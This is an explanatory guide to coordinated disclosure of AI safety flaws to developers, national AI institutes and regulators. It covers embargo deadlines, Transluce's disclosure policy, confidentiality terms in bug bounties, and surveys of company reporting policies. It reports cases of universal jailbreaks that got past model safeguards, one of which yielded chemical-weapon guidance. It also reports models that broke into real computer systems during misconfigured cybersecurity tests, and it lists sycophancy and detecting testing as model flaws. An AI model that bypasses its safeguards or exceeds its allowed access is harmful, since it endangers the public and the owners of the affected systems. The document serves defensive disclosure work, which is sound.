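# Disclosing AI Safety Vulnerabilities to National AI Institutes and Regulators

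## What coordinated disclosure is and who takes part

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a weakness first to the people who can fix it, giving them a limited time to do so, and then publishing it. Security researchers developed the practice for ordinary software. People who test AI systems have begun to use it, with uneven results, because an AI company may have no obvious place to send a report and may have its own view of which problems warrant one.

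In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, had a technique that got past the safeguards of a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI) across many kinds of harmful request. The evidence included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes problems with the model itself and refers them to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

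A finder in that position could write again or look for an acquaintance inside the company. The finder could also go to an organization that handles such reports professionally, a government institute, a regulator, or the other developers whose models may have the same weakness. Many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X, which warns the public but also gives the technique to anyone who wants to use it before the company has fixed the weakness. If the finder says nothing, the weakness stays open to the next person who finds it.

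### The basic terms

People in this field use half a dozen words that sound interchangeable and aren't. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | A homework helper for children gives betting tips, although its maker promises that it won't |
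| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone with bad intent could exploit | A stranger could trick an email assistant into forwarding its owner's private messages |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to harm, with or without bad intent | A hospital's dosage assistant sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms |
| Incident | A real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened | A nurse follows the wrong dose and a patient falls ill |
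| Jailbreak | A technique that gets past a model's safeguards | A user gets a model to write a scam letter that it normally refuses to write |
| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests | One reusable technique gets a model to help with fraud, malware and weapons alike |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these words, and its definition closely follows one for software vulnerabilities. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the American coordination centre CERT/CC, defines those vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.) *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys twelve systems for reporting AI problems and proposes a shared one, uses almost the same wording for AI flaws but extends the policy to cover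 safety and "other undesirable effects". That extension leaves much more room for disagreement, because most engineers can agree that a program has leaked a password but will agree less readily that a chatbot has been too encouraging.

Hazards and vulnerabilities are less distinct than they look in the table. Longpre and colleagues define both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability". To sort actual reports, they ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Both answers can be yes, because a vulnerability that a criminal has exploited has also produced an incident.

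Universal jailbreaks are more serious than isolated failures. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on model safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), contrasts a model that once said something toxic with "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, although on some models and topics finding one now takes experts much longer than it did. Some British officials prefer the term "safeguard bypass" for a jailbreak.

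### How software security arrived at a deadline

In November 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA had Carnegie Mellon University set up CERT/CC to deal with events like the Morris worm, a self-copying program that had disrupted much of the early internet weeks earlier. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) summarises the centre's first charter, which made it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities and gave it the job of helping experts talk to one another. It has coordinated disclosures ever since.

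Having a place to send reports did not by itself get bugs fixed. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier says that software companies tended to ignore vulnerabilities that researchers reported privately, and sometimes threatened legal action. When researchers then announced that a vulnerability existed but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical" and still ignored it. By his account, companies started repairing their products only when researchers published all the details, a practice known as full disclosure. Its main outlet became Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in 1993 partly out of dissatisfaction with CERT/CC. Bugtraq's contributors published whether or not the software's maker had responded.

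Schneier argues that software companies have little financial reason to fix vulnerabilities, which mostly hurt their customers, unless bad publicity gives them one. But publishing a vulnerability also informs attackers. Under a compromise that its inventors called "responsible disclosure", researchers tell the company first and give it time to act, but can still publish if it doesn't. Schneier thinks this works only as long as the threat of full disclosure stays credible. He writes as an advocate and gives no figures, but Google has since published some that are consistent with his argument.

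In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. Shawn Hernan, who led the centre's vulnerability handling team, posted the notice, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), to Bugtraq, a mailing list that CERT/CC's critics had built. Government Technology reported at the time that the centre still refused to publish working attack code.

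CERT/CC has kept its 45-day rule. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it argues against a shorter limit because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues against staying silent until a fix exists, because finders who see no responsible way to publish often conclude that they must go public to force the company to act.

The better-known figure is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, did much to establish it. Before adopting the deadline, Google's researchers had let the software's maker choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team uses the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that older practice, whereas CERT/CC uses it for a process with a deadline. By July 2025, the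 team had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published only 95 of them without a patch, so makers had fixed about 95.5% in time.

That speed is impressive, but Project Zero acknowledges that some companies prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the speed may therefore have come from delaying other finders' reports, and a lone researcher who sets the same 90-day deadline shouldn't expect the same response.

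The 90-day disclosure limit is a convention, not a law. In *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC puts the normal range at 45 to 90 days and advises both sides to treat a stated limit as an opening for negotiation. Limits are now getting shorter. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will keep its 90-day limit for now, then cut it to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a fix, since attackers with AI tools can now work back from a patch to the bug almost at once. The AI developer Anthropic, which uses its models to find bugs in other people's software, will cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs and 45 for the rest, starting with reports from 1 January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A 90-day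 wait made sense when a bug could stay private for months, but when one model finds a bug now, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

All of these limits concern bugs in ordinary software, and how long to hold back a finding about an AI model is a separate question.

### From discovery to publication

The process has five steps: find, report, confirm, fix, and publish. CERT/CC summarizes it as each participant repeatedly asking what to do with the knowledge and who else needs to know. It ends when there is nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

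The finder first decides whether to disclose the problem at all, and doing nothing is sometimes reasonable. A report has to include enough detail for a stranger to reproduce the problem. For an AI system, the product's name is not enough. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, and the route by which the finder reached it, such as a website or another company's app. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel also recommend stating how often the bad output appears, since a model may answer the same request differently each time.

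The finder normally sends the report to the developer first, and CERT/CC considers it common for the developer to acknowledge it within a day or two. If the developer doesn't respond, the finder can turn to a coordinator. When Anthropic is the finder, it currently aims to contact a coordinator after 30 days without a response, and it will shorten that wait to 15 days in January 2027.

Next the developer tries to reproduce the problem and decides how urgent it is. Many disputes start at this stage. When a company tells Project Zero that it won't fix a bug, the team publishes the details, reasoning that there is no need for secrecy if the company doesn't consider the bug a security problem. This gives companies a motive to assess reports carefully. If the developer accepts the report, it prepares a fix, and a good finder checks that the fix works. Project Zero has seen first attempts that were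 incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

Publication is usually through an advisory that describes the problem and the remedy. Users of installed software then have to apply the update, which can take a long time. If the product runs on the developer's own servers, as most commercial chatbots do, the developer can change it for everyone at once.

An embargo, the agreed period of secrecy between report and publication, can also end early. If attackers are already using a vulnerability, Google and Anthropic both cut the limit to seven days. Someone else may also find the same bug, or one of the parties may leak it. CERT/CC warns that leaks grow more likely with every extra party and every extra week. Experienced people disagree about how widely to share a report before publication. CERT/CC shares it with anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, and with operators of critical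 infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Project Zero by default refuses to share with third parties, because it has seen leaks and slower fixes when others shared. A finder considering telling three AI developers and two governments faces the same trade-off between the benefits of sharing and the risk of leaks and delays.

### The parties and their powers

The finder knows about the vulnerability but usually has no leverage except the ability to publish. A contract can remove even that, for instance when a bug bounty requires the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

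The developer is the only party that can change the model. It also decides which reports its channels accept and, in most cases, how severe a finding is. Any companies that have built products on the model may need a warning so they can protect their own customers.

A coordinator takes in the report, passes it to everyone affected and arranges the timing of publication. At CERT/CC, the finder fills in a form and the staff check the claims. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, they may turn down even a valid report because it is minor or they lack the time. If they accept it, they contact the company and begin planning for publication. CERT/CC can't order anyone to fix anything. Its influence comes from its reputation and the planned publication date. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the non-profit MITRE do related work, though Longpre and colleagues found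 that AI researchers knew these bodies even less well than software security experts did.

National AI institutes are newer. The British government set up AISI in November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its closest American counterpart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI has tested more than 30 models and works with developers to strengthen safeguards. For its first two years, it shared results mostly within government and with the developers.

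A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. The European Union's AI Office is one example. Workplace safety regulators, such as OSHA in the United States and HSE in Britain, have such powers over employers and can be relevant when an AI system endangers people at work.

National AI institutes test and advise, while regulators can compel companies to act. Outsiders easily confuse them because both are public bodies with an interest in AI safety. If AISI shows a developer that a safeguard fails and the developer does nothing, AISI can repeat the advice and inform ministers. A regulator can require an answer if the law it enforces covers the problem. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* treats regulators as a separate part of the country's approach, focused on how people use AI in particular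 settings. A finder should therefore contact an institute for an expert opinion on a jailbreak, and a regulator to have a company forced to act.

### Where AI strains the software model

Many AI flaws have no clean patch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model's behaviour, unlike that of ordinary software, comes from data rather than a programmer's logic, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

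One flaw may also affect several developers. In an extreme case, CERT/CC published a note on a weakness in all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard machine learning method. It could not work out whom to notify, because the method's inventors had no control over the products that used it and nobody had a list of those products.

People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues concede that any definition of a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior", and that others may dispute theirs.

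## Which AI findings to hold back, and for how long

A finder who keeps a flaw private for two months leaves people exposed to it for two months without their knowledge. An embargo is worth that cost only if four things are true:

1. A fix exists.
2. The developer will make it before the embargo ends.
3. People who would misuse the flaw won't learn of it in the meantime.
4. The public gains more from the delay than from an early warning.

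When all four hold, waiting is clearly right, because publishing before the fix could do serious harm and publishing afterwards does little. When one of them fails, publishing everything at once may still be wrong. If nobody knows how to fix a flaw, for example, a 60-day embargo achieves nothing, because the flaw will be just as dangerous when the embargo ends. The finder then has to choose between publishing now and withholding the dangerous part permanently, which needs stronger reasons than a delay does.

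A finder can also hold back part of a finding and publish the rest. Announcing that a model has a universal jailbreak reveals less than explaining the idea behind it, and far less than posting the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers' confidentiality terms divide findings in roughly this way. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts private, but could describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the jailbreak or a set period has passed.

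### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has written disclosure rules specifically for AI. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version of 27 August 2026), Transluce sorts each finding into one of two groups before considering a deadline.

The first group is "security vulnerabilities". To belong there, a weakness must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

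- It has a clear definition, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly make it.

This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of "vulnerability" because it excludes weaknesses that attackers can use but nobody can repair. Ordinary cybersecurity problems generally qualify. What Transluce calls a "small minority" of weaknesses in a model's safeguards also qualify, either because they concern high-priority dangers such as biological or cyber attacks or because they work broadly enough to be used for such purposes, as universal jailbreaks do.

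Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer first and publishes it later. If the system is already open to the public, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer. The two can agree to a longer delay, but only if the developer has made a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

Most of the problems Transluce assesses in model behaviour and safeguards fall into the other group, "behavioural flaws". Examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, hate speech, and a model's ability to detect testing. These have no default embargo, and Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists or the problem is an unsolved scientific one, and whether the developer is likely to act during the notice period. It also considers whether secrecy would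 help or harm the public, who might use the information to choose a safer product.

Those considerations cover every premise of the argument for an embargo except that the flaw is still secret. Google and Anthropic shorten their disclosure deadlines for software bugs to seven days when attackers are already exploiting them, but Transluce has no equivalent rule. Transluce could still publish early, because 60 days is a maximum, but a developer can't tell from the policy when it would.

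### What Transluce may do differently

The most important of Transluce's several exceptions covers dangerous details. Transluce may withhold anything that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit, such as specific instructions for making chemical or biological weapons, and may tell the developer more than it tells the public. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) gives evaluators similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*

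Withholding findings makes a report harder to trust because readers can't check the missing material. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, partly addresses this. It decides what to withhold by consulting a published set of dangerous topics, outside experts, or both, and it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Developers may identify confidential business information for removal, but SecureBio gives them no authority to remove unfavourable results.

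Another exception protects the evaluation itself. Transluce gives the developer representative examples of an attack but may keep some back. It can then use those to check whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples it was given. SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks private for a similar reason.

Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. That gives companies a reason to behave well, but an unfixed jailbreak would hurt people who had no part in the company's conduct. For a jailbreak that helps with weapons, skipping the notice also gives up the best chance of a fix. The exception makes more sense for behavioural flaws, where early publication is less likely to help an attacker.

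The exception for binding agreements is the hardest to defend, though probably unavoidable. Transluce sometimes gets privileged access to a system under a non-disclosure agreement that may prevent it from following its own policy, in which case it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows. The evaluators with the deepest access may therefore be the least free to publish what they find. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators working inside AI companies be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had, and the broader terms of the evaluation. If those terms were public, outsiders could at least tell whether a contract might explain an evaluator's silence.

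### Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard comes with a checklist, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the forum's other founding members include the evaluator METR, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio, and that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

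As Transluce describes it, Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. Publishing the policy is useful in a dispute because the developer can read the rules before it receives a report, and outsiders can check later whether the evaluator followed them. But as described, the requirement would allow two evaluators to set quite different deadlines and both comply.

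The rest of the standard, as SecureBio describes it, covers sufficient access to the model, conflicts of interest, evaluators' control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a set of government and African evaluation projects and found that it fitted some of them imperfectly because it was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems. Someone who finds a jailbreak at home is even further from that setting, but can still borrow from the standard by telling the developer in the first message what they intend to publish and when.

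### Whether a fix exists and will come in time

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google, as the previous section noted, thinks such fixes take long-term work. These views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a single jailbreak from the weakness that allows it. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A developer can block one of these within weeks and still have dozens left. An embargo can therefore give a developer time to fix a particular jailbreak and still leave the public only slightly safer.

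Whether the developer will act in time depends heavily on who reports the vulnerabilities and how many they report. Software makers met Project Zero's 90-day limit for nearly all of its reports. But Anthropic has reported on a much larger scale, with a lower share patched so far. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, most of them found by its models in the preceding year. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and, to the company's knowledge, patched 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight.

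The comparison isn't entirely fair. Many of Anthropic's reports were recent, and patches take time. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without review by an outside security firm, so some may be false alarms. But an open-source project may have only a few people to read its reports, and a deadline doesn't increase the number they can handle. Anthropic's policy is to pace its submissions to what maintainers can handle.

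Much less is known about how quickly developers fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly developers respond, and they want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, so he has better contacts than most finders. Even so, the two report that developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetable for changing safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. The reasonable course is to ask the developer early for a date and a description of the planned fix. If the developer can supply neither, the finder has little reason to extend an embargo.

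Finders miss deadlines too. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, and expected another 168 to reach it within 30 days. By November, Anthropic was publishing details of findings whose window had closed. Finders who let a deadline pass without explanation make their next deadline less credible.

### Whether the secret will keep

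In August 2026, an open-source programmer tested how much an attacker would need to know to find an undisclosed bug. The programmer's AI agents found the bug "*just by knowing roughly what it was about*", before the public patch was available (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). The programmer concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they respond to security problems. Simon Willison, a software developer whom Schneier also quotes, thinks discovery this fast appears incompatible with how open-source projects now run embargoes.

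This is one person's account of one bug, but in another case separate teams found the same bug without any rumour. In 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language used to run many websites. Another security company, Wiz, independently found and reported that flaw and a second one. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for handling such flaws, which it drew from the two-month response. Under this plan, the people managing an embargo would reconsider their timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repairs are raising the risk to users. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

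The evidence comes from software and needs adjustment before it is applied to AI models. An agent looking for a bug in an open-source program can read the code, while an attacker facing a commercial chatbot sees only its replies, and the developer may notice thousands of suspicious requests. But if someone can assemble a universal jailbreak from public techniques, others can do so without any hint. Secrecy probably protects a jailbreak best when an expert needed a long time to find it, and a finder who needed only an afternoon should assume that somebody else has it.

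The risk that someone else will find the same vulnerability is a reason to shorten embargoes and to say less while they last. If a researcher posts that they have broken a named model's safeguards and will explain how next month, attackers learn which model to search and perhaps what to search for, and users get almost nothing to act on.

Anthropic proves what it has found without giving such hints by publishing a hash of each finding. A program computes this string of characters from the details, and nobody can practically turn it back into them. Before Anthropic reports a bug, it reveals only the hash and a date. It adds its severity assessments after the report, and names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then check the published details against the hash. Someone who finds a jailbreak could likewise publish a hash of a written report, and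 would have evidence of the date if the developer later denied having heard of the problem.

### The limits now in use

Most published time limits concern ordinary software. Of those below, only Transluce's apply to findings about AI systems.

| Who sets the limit | What it covers | Usual limit | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Software | 45 days | Exceptions for unusual cases |
| Project Zero | Software | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days if attackers are already using the bug |
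| Anthropic | Bugs its models find in others' software | 90 days now; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 for the rest | 7 days if attackers are already using the bug; 14 extra days on request if a fix is under way |
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in publicly available AI systems | 60 days | Longer by agreement, if the developer is making a good-faith effort |
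| Transluce | Behavioural flaws in AI systems | None | Case by case |

The figures aren't quite comparable even within software. In Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the 30 days are the wait before the company shares details with defenders, and a patch can end that wait sooner. Anthropic then generally waits another 30 days after the patch before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. It also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a lower rating can mean 45 days instead of 30. The extensions are partly meant to avoid disputes like the one Tech Brew describes from 2015, when Google and Microsoft argued over a rigid 90-day limit.

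Anthropic's policy generally doesn't cover reports that outsiders send to the company, which come under a separate policy. An outsider who finds a jailbreak in a Claude model therefore can't expect the company to accept the 30-day limit.

The right disclosure window may be shorter for an AI flaw than for a software flaw, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to wait for anyone to install an update. But it may also be longer, because changing a model's training can take many attempts and cause new problems, while a developer may be able to patch a faulty line of code in a day. Transluce gives no reason for choosing 60 days over 45 or 90. OpenAI is asking researchers and maintainers how long disclosure windows should be even for software, a question people have argued about since the 1990s. Sixty days is a sensible opening position for a finder, but nobody has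 shown that it is the right number.

### Three findings that need different treatment

A universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons fits Transluce's test well. Hardly anyone thinks the behaviour acceptable, the developer can usually block that particular jailbreak, and malicious actors could use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Early warning does little for the public, since people can't protect themselves from a biological attack by switching chatbots. The finder should give the developer the whole technique and keep it from nearly everyone else.

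If the jailbreak still works on day 60, publishing the prompts would force the developer to act, but it would also make them available to anyone who wanted a weapon. Transluce's exception for dangerous details allows the finder to meet the deadline by announcing that the jailbreak exists, naming the model, and describing how the developer responded, while keeping the technique and the harmful outputs private.

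A developer could dismiss such an announcement as "theoretical", as software companies once did, and the finder couldn't rebut this in public without publishing something dangerous. The best reply is to have a competent third party confirm the result in private. That is weaker evidence than a public demonstration, but publicly demonstrating a finding about a biological weapon is too dangerous.

Sycophancy is nearly the opposite case, because no attacker is involved and secrecy protects nobody. A chatbot might, for example, agree with users who believe they should stop taking prescribed medicine. People may disagree about where encouragement ends and sycophancy begins, and the developer may not know how to train the behaviour away without making the model cold or unhelpful. But users and their families can act on a warning straight away, by no longer asking the chatbot for medical advice or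 by choosing another one.

So the finder should normally publish soon, and wait only for a particular reason. One good reason would be that the behaviour appeared with a recent update, because the developer could then restore the earlier version within days. Another is to let the developer correct factual errors in the report, and a week is plenty of time for that. In either case the finder should remove personal details from any real conversations, as Transluce's policy allows.

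A flaw in an open-weight model is harder to handle. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can repair the next version but can't recall the copies people already have. No fix exists for those copies, so an embargo doesn't give the developer time to repair them.

Advance notice can still help companies that host open-weight models. Many users reach the models through these hosts, which can add filters on their own servers. Transluce's policy allows for telling such hosts about flaws that may affect them. A short embargo, perhaps a few weeks, is worthwhile to give them time to prepare. After that, the finder should tell the public which model has the problem, so that businesses using it can add their own protections or replace it.

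Whether to publish the technique depends on the harm the flaw could cause. If the flaw causes harm by accident, such as dangerously wrong medical doses, full details help everyone who runs the model and give an attacker little. The case for withholding is stronger if the flaw unlocks help with weapons, and Transluce singles out open-weight models as a case for withholding details because the developer can't feasibly patch them. But secrecy also protects least with these models, because anyone with the weights can search for the same flaw privately, without the developer noticing. Withholding the technique still makes sense if publishing it would save an attacker a lot of work, but less so the easier the flaw is to find. Finders should be honest about how easy that is and not assume that every jailbreak needs to be kept secret.

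### When one flaw affects several developers

An attack that works on one company's model is often worth testing on others, because the developers may all have the same weakness. If it works on those models too, each developer could fix its own, but one careless developer could undermine the embargo by publishing early or by announcing a fix in enough detail to show attackers what to try on the other models.

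Transluce may share details of such a vulnerability with other developers that it reasonably believes are affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to notify all affected developers at the same time, under a single limited embargo. That seems better than notifying them one by one, because the first developer's 60 days could run out before the last has had time to act. Notifying them all at once may not be possible if the finder used a bug bounty, since the confidentiality terms may not clearly permit telling a second company.

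Everyone affected can be told at the same time without being given the same details. Under OpenAI's plan for software flaws, the software's maintainers make the final decision on who gets early access. They weigh what an organisation can do to protect others, how long it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each participant then gets only the information its role requires. If a jailbreak were handled this way, the developer of an affected model would need the working prompts, while a business that uses the model might need only a warning and a suggested filter.

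A case from 2026 shows how badly several announcements about one problem can go. In May, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for developers. OpenAI attributed its incidents to a misconfigured test environment. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the live internet. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), the four companies then disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had inadvertently broken into three company systems.

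People following the news had reason to think that AI models were escaping from one company after another. Constantin's news site had reported in August that one testing firm was behind the first three companies' incidents, but Irregular did not confirm that all four were the same issue until after Google's disclosure. Constantin argues that one faulty test environment is mainly evidence about a supplier, whereas four companies independently losing control of their models would be evidence about the models. The outcome still wasn't harmless, because the models broke into real systems.

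These incidents had already caused harm, so the usual argument for an embargo was weaker. Irregular was one firm with one test set-up to correct, and it is hard to see how staggering the announcements helped to correct it. A short joint statement on a common date would have given the public an accurate picture seven weeks sooner. A tester with several affected clients should try to agree on the date and the statement with them at the start, before each company's lawyers and press office develop their own timetable.

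Large developers already have a private channel for telling one another about such problems. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had argued that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks, and ways to reduce them, to each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, signed an agreement to do this. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats, and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced AI, including jailbreaks. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a hearing in June that the members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

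About a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the channel to share vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The update contains no figures, so readers can't tell whether members share every serious jailbreak or a handful a year, or how long it takes another company to fix a problem after a warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for information on how much members use the channel.

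The channel also has a gap for outside finders, because the agreement covers sharing among its signatories. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI can ask the company to pass it on to Google through the Forum, but can't make it do so. SpaceXAI, which answered Barton-Cooper's report with an automated email, isn't a Forum member. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced models. Until that works, a finder with a jailbreak that works on several developers' models should contact each affected developer directly and tell each one that the others know.

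## Company reporting programmes, confidentiality terms and legal risk

A finder who wants to tell both a developer and a government should read the developer's terms before sending anything, because accepting them can rule out telling the government. The biological-misuse bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants to sign an NDA. Participants then generally need the company's permission to show their results to anyone else, so a government may learn only what the company chooses to pass on. Someone who finds the same jailbreak outside these programmes has signed no NDA, but may also have no promise that the company won't close their account or sue them.

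### Programmes, bounties and report buttons

A vulnerability disclosure programme is a company's published invitation to report flaws, with rules on which reports the company will consider and how finders should behave. A bug bounty adds payment and often stricter conditions. In a private bounty, the company picks the participants and may not publish the scope. An in-product report button, such as the thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply, lets any user flag that reply.

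Google relies on its report buttons to collect reports of jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they received no acknowledgement after clicking thumbs-down, and a separate form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might not act. Neither the button nor the form had a place to explain a technique, so they are poorly suited to reporting a universal jailbreak. A developer that blocks only the flagged reply may leave the technique working everywhere else.

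Many companies run their programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects them with security researchers. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a company can disable public disclosure. The finder may still ask to publish, but can't if the company refuses or doesn't reply. This applies even to reports that the company has closed as duplicates or as not applicable, so a company can decide that a finding isn't a vulnerability and still stop the finder from publishing it. Project Zero, by contrast, publishes when a company declines to fix a bug.

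### What AI companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, the web and each company's own site for a way to report vulnerabilities. They found 168 policy documents, of which 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They coded those 48 passage by passage and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

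About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty and 16% an unpaid programme. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no public channel at all. Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups:

| Group | Companies | Share | Approach to AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | The policy explains which AI reports the company wants, or where else to send them |
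| Silent | 115 | 44% | The company accepts vulnerability reports, but its policy doesn't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | The company has no reporting channel (96 companies) or rejects all AI reports (7) |

The labels can be misleading. Most "restrictive" companies haven't set up a reporting channel. Silent companies may accept AI reports in practice, as the coding tool Cursor has done. A "proactive" company may still refuse jailbreak reports, as Google and Meta do.

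Companies were most willing to accept reports of threats to their own systems and property. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, accepted reports of it. Only three of eleven accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted reports of hallucinations, where a model makes things up. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may not be feasible to fix completely. The first reason is weak when the user wants help with a weapon, because that puts other people at risk.

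Piao and colleagues compared these policies with actual harm by linking about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems.

The two percentages measure different things, and the database relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot that invents a scandal about a politician than a data leak that a company quietly repairs. The gap is still large enough to matter to finders, who will often have evidence of a common kind of harm but no programme that accepts it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems through a dedicated safety channel, though they don't argue that companies should pay bounties for all of them.

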